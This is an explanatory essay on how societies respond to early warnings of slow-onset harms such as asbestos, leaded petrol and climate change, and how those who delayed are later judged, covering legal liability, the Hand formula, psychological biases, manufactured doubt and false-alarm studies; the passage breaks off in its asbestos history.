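# Warnings about slow-onset harms and how those who delayed are later judged

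## Slow-onset harms, warnings and later judgement

Some harms take decades to become visible, but in many cases somebody saw them coming. Well-known examples are asbestos, leaded petrol, infected blood and greenhouse gas emissions. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects such histories and examines when the early warnings came and whether and how anyone used them.

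A society may act late even though experts warned it for decades. Whether people should later judge it differently from a society that nobody warned is a question for moral philosophy and law. Psychologists can measure whether people actually do. The two answers may differ, since people might blame the warned society more heavily and be wrong to.

A society that failed to act on a warning seems more at fault than one that was never warned, because it had a chance to prevent the harm. But some warnings are false alarms, about harms that would not have come even if nobody had acted, and the people deciding at the time could not be sure whether theirs was one. People who judge them decades later know that the harm came, so they tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias.

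### What makes a harm slow-onset

A slow-onset harm is damage that builds up over years or decades, with no particular day on which it begins. A generation may pass between the first chance to act and the first plain sign of damage, and people who act, or fail to act, see little result of their choice for years. The United Nations disaster office, UNDRR, gives the example of desertification, whose impact is hard to assess because it has no clear start or end date.

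A flood forecast can be checked much sooner than a warning about a slow-onset harm. Da Costa, Ebert and colleagues describe the July 2021 floods in Luxembourg in *Signals without action* (2026). From 7 July, forecasts pointed to possible heavy rain. Official warnings began on 13 July, and flooding began early on 14 July. Within about a week, anyone could see whether the forecasts had been right and what harm the late response had caused.

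Researchers have no settled term for harms that develop slowly. Schäfer, Jorks and colleagues (2021), in *Slow-onset Processes and Resulting Loss and Damage*, found no official definition in the climate field and counted thirteen different slow-onset terms in reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change since 2007. Their own definition covers processes, such as sea level rise, that unfold over years to centuries without a clear start or end. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, prefer "creeping crisis", meaning a threat that develops over time, with smaller events foreshadowing it and authorities doing too little to address it. Calling something a creeping crisis therefore assumes that authorities did too little, while "slow-onset harm" leaves that question open.

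Staupe-Delgado writes in *Overcoming barriers to proactive response in slow-onset disasters* (2019) that authorities often ignore slow-onset disasters until they become emergencies, although the long lead time should in theory make them easier to manage than sudden ones. He attributes this partly to scattered damage, which attracts little political attention. By the time these disasters become emergencies, the damage has often become "unnecessarily costly to reverse", he writes in *Progress, traditions and future directions in research on disasters involving slow-onset hazards* (2019).

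### Four verdicts

People who say that a society should have listened to a warning may mean that its decision was mistaken, that particular people are to blame, that somebody is liable for the damage, or that those responsible deserve to lose their reputations. These judgements rest on different grounds, so an argument for one may not support the others.

A decision was mistaken if another choice was better, given what the people deciding knew or could have found out. Calling a decision mistaken is a kind of grading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) describes the view of the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who compared such grading to judging one apple better than another in a supermarket. In his example, a referee can mark down a young philosopher's poor writing without blaming the philosopher for it.

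Blame adds the claim that a person did wrong without a sufficient excuse. Erin Kelly separates excuses from justifications in *What Is an Excuse?* (2013). A justification would show that the act was not wrong, whereas an excuse limits how much blame is fair for an act that was still wrong. The excuse that matters most for slow harms is excusable ignorance, which means not knowing of a harm that one could not reasonably be expected to know about. A warning puts that excuse in doubt. Philosophers disagree about whether blame also requires an emotion such as resentment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Nero, whom it seems possible to blame for the burning of Rome without resenting him. Defenders of the emotional view reply that this is only a judgement that Nero was blameworthy. For decisions whose makers are long dead, that judgement is usually what is at issue,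 whether or not it counts as blame.

Liability is a duty to repair or pay for a harm, and it can exist without blame. Legal systems make different choices about how far liability without blame should extend, as two responses to industrial pollution show. The defendant in the House of Lords case *Cambridge Water Company v. Eastern Counties Leather Plc* (1993) was a tannery in the English village of Sawston. Its workers had regularly spilled small amounts of a degreasing solvent while topping up machines, and at least 3,200 litres had entered the ground by 1976. The solvent sank about 50 metres through the chalk and collected in pools. From there it moved in the groundwater, at roughly 8 metres a day, towards a borehole 1.3 miles away that a water company bought in 1976 to supply the public. Nobody noticed until 1983, when a chemist who tested water for the water company tested the tap water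 in his own home.

The Court of Appeal awarded the water company more than £1 million. The House of Lords reversed the award because nobody at the tannery could reasonably have foreseen the damage at the time of the spills, when everyone expected spilled solvent to evaporate. Lord Goff also rejected the argument that the tannery should at least pay for seepage that continued after the danger became known, because the solvent was by then out of the tannery's control.

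American law on hazardous waste sites takes the opposite approach. *Superfund Liability*, a summary of the 1980 clean-up law by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes liability that covers acts from before the law existed and that a company cannot escape by showing it took ordinary care. Where several parties caused a harm that cannot be divided between them, any one of them may have to pay for the whole clean-up. The EPA says in another explanation that fault is not required. In a case like Sawston, the tannery would probably have had to pay under that law, though its managers would have been no more to blame than they were in England.

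Similarly, Piovarchy argues in *Blame in the Aftermath of Excused Wrongdoing* that people with an excuse may still acquire a moral duty to make reparation. But warnings do matter under the English rule. Lee (1994), in *Cambridge Water v. Eastern Counties Leather*, concluded from the judgment that once damage is reasonably foreseeable, liability is strict, meaning that it does not require carelessness. A sound report to the tannery's manager in 1960 might therefore have changed the result.

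Leaders and institutions can lose their reputations without a court ruling or a careful weighing of their excuses. Boin and colleagues expect creeping crises to be particularly damaging to reputations, because a long build-up makes it hard for leaders to argue that "they could not see it coming" or that they had no time. The public may then lose faith in the institution as well as in its leaders. This is a prediction about what people will think, and it can come true even where the blame is undeserved. For example, an agency may lose trust over a decision that none of its present staff made.

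### The Hand formula

Calling a decision mistaken requires a standard for how much precaution was reasonable. The best-known one in law comes from the American judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from its moorings in New York harbour and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but the attendant had been ashore for twenty-one hours and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless.

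Hand answered that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury if it happens (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting them is negligent if B < PL. He held that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Weather forecasters arrived at much the same rule. Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues (2021), in *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather*, trace it to a 1952 paper by Thompson: take protective action if the probability of the event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss. In 1976 Murphy extended the rule to cases where protection reduces the loss without removing it. That extension is essential for slow-onset harms, since some of the damage may already be past preventing. The relevant loss is the avoidable harm, the part of the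 total that action at a given date would still prevent. With p for the probability that the warning is right, H for the avoidable harm and C for the cost of acting, the rule becomes

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H.

The fraction C / H is the threshold probability, and it is often low. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives one tenth as a typical ratio of cost to loss for users of weather warnings. At that ratio, someone who protects against ten threats breaks even if nine are false alarms. A false alarm therefore does not show that acting on the warning was a mistake.

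*The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article in the *California Law Review*, accepts several objections to the formula as valid, including that it puts a money value on life and ignores the rights of people who never consented to the risk. It also objects to adding up costs and benefits across people. In the 1970s Ford defended leaving an $11 safety feature out of its Pinto cars by arguing that fitting it to all of them would cost $137 million and prevent only $49.5 million of harm. The jury found Ford negligent. The article proposes comparing the heaviest burden that a precaution would place on any one person with the heaviest expected loss that any one person would otherwise face. For the Pinto, that means comparing $11 with a risk of burning to death.

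With slow-onset harms, the people who pay for a precaution may also belong to a different generation from the people it protects, so comparing total costs and benefits can hide who pays and who benefits. Comparing totals is still useful as a first test. Where a cheap precaution funded by many taxpayers would spare a few families a grave injury, comparing the effects on individuals would probably favour acting even more strongly than comparing totals.

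### A town and its wells

An invented case shows how the rule works over time. In 1980 an engineer warns a town council that solvent leaking from a closed factory will have poisoned the town's wells by 2020. Her warning is credible because she is competent and brings measurements the council could check. Sealing the site costs 10 million whenever it is done. If she is right, sealing it in 1980 prevents 100 million in harm, and sealing it later prevents less. All sums are in constant prices, without interest.

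| Year of sealing | Avoidable harm if she is right | Sealing is worthwhile above a probability of |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 100 million | 10% |
| 1990 | 75 million | 13.3% |
| 2000 | 50 million | 20% |
| 2010 | 25 million | 40% |

Each threshold is 10 million divided by the avoidable harm. The cost of sealing never changes, but in this example waiting thirty years quadruples the probability the council needs to justify it. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 15% throughout. Sealing then has an expected benefit of 15 million in 1980 and 11.25 million in 1990, both more than it costs. By 2000 the expected benefit is 7.5 million, and the council would be right to refuse, but only because earlier councils had not sealed when the benefit was higher.

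In practice, evidence often grows while a harm develops, and the probability can overtake the rising threshold. If new measurements put the probability at 50% in 2010, sealing is again worthwhile, with an expected benefit of 12.5 million. But by then much of the loss is unavoidable. Even if the engineer is right, sealing in 2010 leaves the town only 15 million better off than never sealing, compared with 90 million if it had sealed in 1980.

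These calculations do not depend on the state of the wells in 2020. If the evidence in 1980 supported a probability of only 5%, declining to seal the wells was reasonable then, even if the water later turned out to be poisoned. The harm might still have been foreseeable, in the sense that a reasonable person with the information of the time would have seen it as a real possibility, but foreseeability alone does not make a precaution worth its cost.

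A council that delayed has one good defence, which is that it may have been waiting to learn more. The thresholds don't cover this case because they compare sealing at a given date with never sealing. Suppose a free study, begun in 1980, would settle the matter by 1990. If the engineer is right, waiting for it costs the town 25 million in harm it can no longer avoid, plus 10 million for sealing; if she is wrong, waiting costs nothing. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 35 million times the probability that she is right, which is less than the 10 million cost of sealing at once if that probability is below about 28.6%. At 15% the council does better to study first, even though the probability is above the 1980 threshold. This defence depends on there being a study. A council that waits ten years and learns nothing must still pay 10 million if it then decides to seal, and if the engineer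 was right, it can no longer prevent 25 million in harm.

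## Why warnings of gradual harm go unheeded

In the invented town, sealing the factory site in 1980 was worth its cost if the engineer had more than a 10% chance of being right. Governments and companies have often declined to take precautions that were worthwhile in this way. For the council to act, the engineer has to word her report so that the councillors understand how sure she is. They have to care about people who will drink the water in forty years, and one of them has to take charge, perhaps while the site's owner argues that the danger is unproven. A warning can fail because any of these conditions isn't met, or for the good reason that it is wrong.

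### Cautious wording

Scientists usually want stronger evidence to announce a danger than officials need to act on it. A researcher testing whether a solvent causes cancer will normally report an effect only if chance alone would produce a result that strong less than 5% of the time. This keeps false findings out of the journals, but in a study of a given size, a stricter test misses more real effects. A council that can take a cheap precaution should act on much weaker evidence. David Gee, in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013), lists this tension among the common barriers that explain decades of delay in the agency's case studies.

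In an interview with Big Think, Richard Clarke, a former US counter-terrorism official who now writes about ignored warnings, gives the example of James Hansen, a climate scientist who expects the sea to rise much faster than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projects. Other experts told Clarke that Hansen was making leaps of faith and not really using the scientific method. Hansen replied that to use that method he would have to melt Greenland repeatedly. He argues that by the time the evidence meets the usual standard, it will be too late to act on it.

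Scientists may also lean towards the milder of two forecasts. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues call this "erring on the side of least drama" in *Climate change prediction* (2013) and suggest that it comes from professional norms such as restraint and dispassion. In support, one of them later wrote in Scientific American that sea level had risen more than two of three earlier IPCC reports had forecast, and that a 2009 review of hundreds of papers had found several areas where scientists' predictions were too low and none where they were too high.

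Other researchers dispute this. Amber Kerr, commenting in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, wrote that predictions of the pace and effects of warming had been broadly accurate since at least 1990. If Kerr is right, caution explains little of the delay on climate change, because governments had roughly correct forecasts for decades and still acted slowly.

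Readers may also misunderstand a correct forecast. When the IPCC calls something "very likely", it means a probability above 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked members of the public what the phrase meant, and the average answer was 62%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). This error would have made no difference in the town, since both figures are above every threshold in the table. It matters for more expensive measures. For example, a measure that costs 70% of the avoidable harm is worth taking at a probability of 90% but not at 62%.

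People in 24 countries made the same kind of error, reading the IPCC's phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their readings improved when they saw the numerical range next to the words. The error also leads people to take "very unlikely" to mean something more probable than the IPCC does. That ought to help warnings about small chances of great harm, but *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports a disadvantage of the word "unlikely". Across eight experiments with 4,150 participants, people who read that an outcome was "unlikely" thought that scientists agreed less about it than people who read that it had "a small probability". An engineer who tells the council that poisoned wells are unlikely may be correctly describing a 15% risk, and the councillors may conclude that experts do not believe in it.

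### Slow change and distant people

Gradual damage is hard to notice as it happens. Creeping normality is the tendency to accept a large change because it arrives in small steps. Jared Diamond used the idea in *Collapse* (2005) to explain how the people of Easter Island could have cut down their last trees. In his account, which other researchers dispute, the forest disappeared over decades, so nobody faced a decision to destroy it.

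A related problem, the shifting baseline, arises when each generation takes the conditions of its own youth as normal. Suppose a fish stock shrinks by 2% a year. After forty years it has lost about 55% of its fish, but a biologist who started work in the twentieth year has seen it fall by only a third and may think the already depleted stock was healthy then. Old records would correct this mistake if people consulted them.

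Heeding a warning about damage that has not begun means giving up something now for a benefit much later. Bazerman observes in *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (2006) that people often prefer $20,000 today to $24,000 in a year, which means they discount the future by more than 20% a year. At a 20% rate, a council deciding in 1980 whether to protect the town's wells would value 100 million in harm in 2020 at about 68,000, and would therefore reject any serious precaution, even if the harm were certain.

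Most people whom a slow-onset harm will hurt are strangers to those who could prevent it, and some are not yet born. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* (Coleman and DeSteno, 2024) reports four experiments, with 4,698 participants, that tested whether people feel less for those who will suffer later. In the first, 399 people read about Mary, who breaks her ankle while jogging. Some read that this happened in 2022, the year of the experiment, and others that it would happen in 2047. Those who read about 2047 felt slightly less distress, by 0.23 standard deviations, though they did not expect Mary to be in significantly less pain. A second experiment, in which 672 people read that Mary had trouble breathing, gave similar results.

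Coleman and DeSteno also asked participants in the second experiment whether they would rather treat three patients now or 300 patients in fifty years. On a scale from 1 (definitely the three) to 7 (definitely the 300), the average answer was 3.2, slightly favouring the three. Some participants may have had reasons other than indifference to future patients, such as expecting medicine to improve.

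In the third experiment, 2,448 people could divide $20 between themselves and a real charity that reduces air pollution. Those who read that the charity helped people living now gave an average of $10.50, while those who read that it helped people living 200 years from now gave $9.89. Coleman and DeSteno attribute the gap to weaker empathy. But participants rated their empathy after choosing their donation, so those who gave less may have reported less empathy to justify their choice. The 6% difference is also far too small to explain decades of inaction.

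The fourth experiment, with 1,179 participants, suggests a remedy. Some participants spent thirty seconds picturing Mary 200 years in the future, including her expression and the sounds she made. They felt about as much empathy as people who had read about her in the present, and more than people who read about the future without the exercise. Bazerman similarly argues that voters can easily picture a factory closing or having to sell their car, but not a flood in Bangladesh decades from now.

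People may neglect future generations because those generations are far away in time or because they are strangers. Law, Amormino and colleagues (2026), in *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, compared the two explanations among 5,801 undergraduates at 35 universities in 12 countries. They measured the students' temporal discounting (how much less they value a benefit because it comes later), social discounting (how much less they value it because it goes to someone less close to them) and concern for future generations. Students who discounted less on either measure cared more about future generations, but social discounting was the stronger predictor. This is a correlation among students, so it does not show that making future people seem more familiar would change anybody's behaviour. But it fits Bazerman's remark that people who speak of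 protecting the earth usually have their own descendants in mind, and start to see future generations as vague groups in distant lands once they have to give something up.

*The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies in which 5,095 Americans valued lives less when they were generations away and when saving them was less certain. Most warnings of slow-onset harm involve both distance and uncertainty. Yet Americans care about future generations more than other Americans think, according to Law, a psychologist who also worked on a separate project on this question. A politician who underestimates this concern may drop a long-term policy that voters would have supported.

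Even people who care about a harm may hesitate to prevent it if prevention also does some damage. Bazerman describes an experiment by Ritov and Baron about a disease that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children. The vaccine would also kill some children, but fewer. Many participants would not vaccinate, even when refusing meant five more deaths per 10,000. Psychologists call this omission bias, a tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by not acting. It favours delay on slow-onset harms because a ban or tax visibly hurts somebody this year, while doing nothing looks harmless.

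### A problem that belongs to nobody

Organisations can fail to act even when their members understand a warning. Bazerman and Michael Watkins call a disaster a "predictable surprise" when it catches an organisation off guard even though its leaders had all the information they needed to anticipate it. In such cases, at least some people know of the problem. It is getting worse and will probably end in a crisis, but those in charge do not give it enough priority to prevent severe damage.

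One of their main examples is the attacks of September 11, 2001. The US government knew that terrorists had hijacked an Air France plane in 1994 and tried to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 it learned of a failed plot that included flying a light plane into CIA headquarters. Official reports had described the weak screening at American airports. But many agencies held parts of this information, and none was specifically responsible for preventing such an attack. Bazerman estimated that sealing every cockpit door would have cost about $1 billion.

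Bazerman and Watkins divide a successful response into recognising the threat, giving it priority and mobilising resources. Bazerman argued in 2006 that the US government's failure on climate change was one of priority rather than recognition, since scientists broadly agreed about the danger and officials who professed doubt were mostly making excuses. Better measurements would therefore have done little to help. He also noted that no group or individual in the government was responsible for making wise decisions about the climate, and that leaders can expect little reward for preventing a disaster that the public never knew about.

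The evidence for the general theory is thinner. A blog review of Bazerman and Watkins's *Predictable Surprises* (2005) complained that the book bases its case largely on just two examples. The definition is also a problem, because leaders may have had all the information they needed without being able to pick it out from the rest at the time. Any large government holds scattered information about many disasters, most of which never happen.

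Clarke and R. P. Eddy tried to solve that problem in *Warnings* (2017). They studied seven disasters that experts had predicted, and called these experts Cassandras, after the woman in Greek myth who could see the future but whom nobody believed. They used these cases to develop a test that assesses the person giving the warning, the people who must respond, the danger itself and the critics.

They describe a sound warner as a recognised expert who works from data and does not habitually predict disasters. Clarke says in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* that Cassandras typically gave their data to other specialists and asked to be proved wrong, but were not. A warning is weakened if critics find errors in its data, but not if they dismiss it out of hand.

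The other parts of the test concern the audience. Decision-makers have plans that a warning would interrupt, and they may be unable to follow the evidence. Harry Markopolos went to the US Securities and Exchange Commission six times with calculations showing that Bernie Madoff's investment fund was a fraud, but the officials he spoke to were lawyers, and by Clarke's account they did not understand him. People also dismiss dangers that have no precedent, a tendency Clarke calls "initial occurrence syndrome" in another interview with Big Think. This is especially a problem with slow-onset harms, because by the time there is a precedent, it may be too late to prevent much of the harm.

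The test therefore combines factors that help show whether a warning is right (the expert's record and the quality of the criticism) with factors that affect whether anyone will listen (the complexity of the danger and the decision-maker's plans). Being complex and unprecedented makes a danger more likely to be ignored, but not more likely to be real.

Clarke and Eddy also had trouble explaining why some sound warnings succeed. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor (2018) notes that at least one expert in the book persuaded people to protect a nuclear site, and that this expert seemed to differ from the others only in being more confident, or perhaps louder. Nobody can yet say how well the test works for dangers decades away. Clarke applies it to Hansen, who, according to *Cultivating Cassandras* in The Pennsylvania Gazette, thinks the sea could rise by several metres in as little as 50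 years. Governments will have to decide whether to believe him long before the result is known.

### Manufactured doubt

People who profit from a hazard can delay action without proving that it is safe. Suppose the evidence suggests a 15% chance that the town's engineer is right. If the owner of the factory site can persuade the council that the chance is 8%, below the 10% threshold, the council will refuse to pay. Persuading the council to wait for more evidence would serve the owner just as well for now.

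Several industries have spread doubt about evidence of harm. Bazerman writes that the tobacco industry knew far more about the dangers of smoking than public health experts did, and spread confusion about those dangers to slow regulation. Gee finds the same strategy of "manufacturing doubt" in the European Environment Agency's case studies of lead, asbestos, beryllium, benzene and climate change. For decades, makers of leaded petrol held a virtual monopoly on research into its effects, which left regulators dependent on them for evidence. They described the usual levels of lead in people's blood as "natural", implying that these levels were safe.

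The argument for delay can change as the evidence improves. In Bazerman's account, opponents of climate measures first said that there was no problem, then that humans had not caused it, and then that it would cost too much to fix. Someone who hears only the latest argument may take it for ordinary caution.

Calls for more research can be sincere, and sometimes they are right. The town's council did better to wait ten years if a free study would then settle the matter. It helps to ask which result would change the mind of the person calling for research, when that result will arrive, and who is paying for the work. Doubt about a product can last a long time if hardly anyone is paid to resolve it. Gee reports that over about two decades the European Union spent only about 3% of a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on investigating their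 possible hazards.

Greater uncertainty may even strengthen the case for acting. For example, suppose damage grows with the square of warming. If the world is certain to warm by 3 degrees, the damage is 9 units. If it is equally likely to warm by 2 or 4 degrees, the damage is 4 or 16 units, averaging 10. The expected warming is the same in both cases, but the expected damage is higher in the uncertain one. This holds only where damage accelerates, as many researchers think it does with climate change.

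Companies mostly defend hazardous products because it pays. Le Menestrel and Rode, whose work Gee summarises, found that in virtually all the agency's cases the industry thought it profitable to carry on, since other people bore most of the cost of the harm. Tee Guidotti, who contributed to the study of beryllium, cites fear and denial as further reasons, and argues that companies need room to change course once the evidence goes against them. That might mean forgiving some past liabilities. Such an amnesty could end a hazard sooner, but people already injured would lose compensation. Some firms have acted early without an amnesty. Johnson & Johnson stopped using ozone-destroying gases in its aerosols in 1977, eight years before scientists discovered the ozone hole.

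### Warning fatigue

People who have heard many false alarms may stop responding to warnings. The best evidence comes from weather forecasting, where warnings are frequent and forecasters record which ones were false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) examined tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

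*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) found a weaker effect in a laboratory experiment. Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. They made worse decisions when false alarms were very common or very rare, but a slightly lower false-alarm rate made no significant difference to whether they followed the advice. Telling them the probability of frost helped more. The two results are compatible because the tornado study could adjust for only some of the many differences between the places it compared, and the laboratory participants had no lives at stake.

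These findings may not carry over to warnings about harms decades away. A family that shelters from a tornado learns within the hour whether it needed to, and over several years it can form an opinion of the local forecasters. Nobody gets that kind of experience with slow-onset harms. If an engineer warns that a town's wells will be contaminated by 2020, clean wells in 1990 do not make the warning a false alarm, even if it has been repeated. People may still tire of hearing it, or distrust it because the same officials or newspapers issued false alarms about unrelated dangers. According to the publisher's description of a book on public alarms by the sociologist Allan Mazur, regulators who act on a false alarm lose credibility and become less able to handle the next risk. This is plausible, but it is not a measurement of fatigue over decades.

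Any sensible policy will produce some false alarms, because a minor precaution can be worth taking even when it will probably prove unnecessary. An authority that tried to keep people from tiring of warnings by issuing them only when it was nearly certain would miss many harms worth preventing.

### The case for ignoring warnings

Decision-makers hear more warnings than they can act on. Each precaution may look worthwhile on its own, but they may not be able to afford them all. Some precautions also create new dangers. Officials without the relevant training cannot easily tell a sound warning from a poor one, and if most warnings are wrong, officials might reasonably ignore the ones they have no time to examine.

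Critics of precaution have published long lists of supposed mistakes, such as the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner checked such claims in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. Hansen and Tickner gave a fuller account in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), published in the European Environment Agency's second volume of case studies.

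Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. Four of the 88 cases qualified. They sorted the other 84 into five categories.

| Category | Reason for rejecting the case | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk (about a third) | Evidence showed a real danger | Acid rain, which damaged some sensitive forests |
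| Jury still out (about a third) | The evidence did not settle the matter | Long-term use of mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | No regulator acted | The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics had considered only some of the dangers | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one danger could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |

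The four accepted cases were all American. In one, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 because it expected a disease called Southern corn leaf blight to return, which it did not. In another, the government required warning labels in 1977 on saccharin, an artificial sweetener that it wrongly believed to cause cancer in humans. In a third, the Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to let food be irradiated to kill germs because of unfounded worries about consumers' health.

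The fourth case was swine flu. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Experts believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine before the programme ended. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination campaign led to some deaths.

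A false alarm of this kind can still have been a reasonable decision. The vaccine programme was to cost $135 million, and the flu pandemic of 1968 had cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a loss that size, the programme was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%. That figure leaves out side effects, a serious omission when a government plans to inject 200 million people. One adviser proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Others thought distribution would then take too long, as it had in 1957, when massive outbreaks began after only about a quarter of the doses had been given. If anyone made a mistake, it was probably in discussing the option of waiting so little.

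Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) replied to the original article that its criteria could make even a non-existent risk count as "real". He objected, for instance, that the article treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and reported statistical associations as proven causes. It also counted fears about dioxin as real on the assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil. If Cox is right, some cases in the largest categories may be false alarms, though his reply does not establish how many.

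Even if every case were in the right category, four out of 88 would not be the error rate for warnings. Hansen and Tickner wanted to know how often regulators act needlessly, so they excluded alarms on which no regulator acted. The supposed link between vaccines and autism was a false alarm of this kind, and it did harm without any regulation because parents in Britain kept their children from being vaccinated. Four out of 88 is also not the error rate for regulation in general, because the 88 cases are complaints that critics chose to publish, and nobody knows how many precautionary measures they were chosen from.

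### What collections of missed warnings leave out

Collections of missed warnings have the opposite defect. Every case study in the European Environment Agency's first volume concerned a hazard for which early warnings had proved right and nobody had taken preventive action. Its editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. Clarke and Eddy likewise chose disasters that had happened and then looked for the experts who had foreseen them.

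A collection of missed warnings cannot show how often warnings are right, because it leaves out the ones that were wrong. Suppose a book describes twenty missed warnings. Experts may have issued forty warnings over the same period, half of them sound, or 2,000, of which 1% were sound. The book would be the same in both cases, but a reader should take the next warning very seriously in the first case and take only small precautions in the second.

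Collections of ignored warnings that came true can also mislead readers about what sound warners are like. If everyone in a collection is a stubborn expert with good data, such experts may usually be right, or they may be just as common among people who warned of disasters that never came. With enough forecasters, some will also be right by luck. If a thousand experts each warn of a different event that has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will seem to have had foresight. These collections also leave out warnings that worked, which are hard to find because a prevented harm can look like one that was never going to happen.

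A better sample would include warnings regardless of how they turned out. Mazur came close to this, as Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes in a review of his book. He took 31 public controversies about health and technology between 1948 and 1971 from a list Edward Lawless published in 1977, and reassessed them with the hindsight of later decades. Eighteen of the 31 warnings were valid. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. Heavily publicised warnings were no more or less likely to be true. If audiences respond mainly to confidence and volume, as the nuclear site in Clarke and Eddy's book might suggest, they are relying on poor guides to whether a warning is true.

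Not every sound warning has these signs. Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* warned of the dangers of the pesticide DDT, was not working as a research scientist. Her book also came out amid other health scares, and Mazur found that warnings issued at such times were less often true.

Mazur's sample is small and contains only warnings that became public controversies. Even if it were a random sample, 18 out of 31 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 40% and 75%. Experts could also dispute some of his verdicts. The estimate is still useful, because even 40% is far above the 10% needed to justify sealing the town's site in 1980. A council that refused because experts are often wrong would need a reason to think the engineer's warning was much weaker than the ones Mazur studied.

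## Asbestos, leaded petrol and ozone-destroying gases: from first warning to action

Asbestos, leaded petrol and the gases that damage the ozone layer are among the best-documented hazards that experts warned about in time. After the first warnings, Britain took a century to ban asbestos, and the United States took half a century to begin phasing out leaded petrol. Governments agreed to cut the ozone-destroying gases after only thirteen years.

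Much of the record comes from the European Environment Agency's two volumes of case studies. *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter of the 2001 volume, explains the method. The editors asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others then did or failed to do, what that cost or saved, and what later decision-makers could learn from it. The authors found the question about costs hardest, partly because most were technical experts rather than economists. This gap matters because, as Andersen and Clubb observe in *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction*, politicians often respond to a warning only after somebody has estimated the cost of ignoring it.

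For its 2013 volume, the European Environment Agency chose authors who had already studied their cases closely, and some had taken part in the disputes they described. Herbert Needleman, who co-wrote the chapter on leaded petrol, did some of the research that discredited the fuel. David Gee, who worked on both the lead and the asbestos chapters, had been a union adviser on health and safety. They know the evidence well, but they are not neutral judges of the people who delayed action.

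### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect factories in Britain, warned in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Her evidence, according to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, was that doctors had attributed workers' lung damage to their jobs and that the government's medical inspector had seen jagged, glass-like particles in the dust under a microscope. Deane wrote that comparing death rates would settle the matter, but that inspectors lacked the time to do it. Two more women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910, in annual reports that circulated widely among politicians. Nobody refuted the inspectors' warnings or followed them up.

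In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry into industrial diseases about a patient who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The man had said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Murray could not confirm this, and the inquiry did not try to. Murray also said that factories were now taking more care over dust, so the disease was less likely. The inquiry left asbestos off its list. The same year, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles.

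Britain's Factory Department looked into asbestos again in 1917 and found too little evidence for further action. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Insurers could turn a customer away on suspicion alone, so they did not necessarily know more than the department did.

The British government commissioned a proper study in 1928, after several deaths and reports in medical journals. Its investigators examined 363 workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter of them. Among those with at least 20 years in the job, the figure was 66%. The true rates were probably higher, because the study left out people who had already quit through ill health. In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust. They covered only part of the manufacturing process, excluded the people who installed insulation, and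 led to only two prosecutions by 1968.

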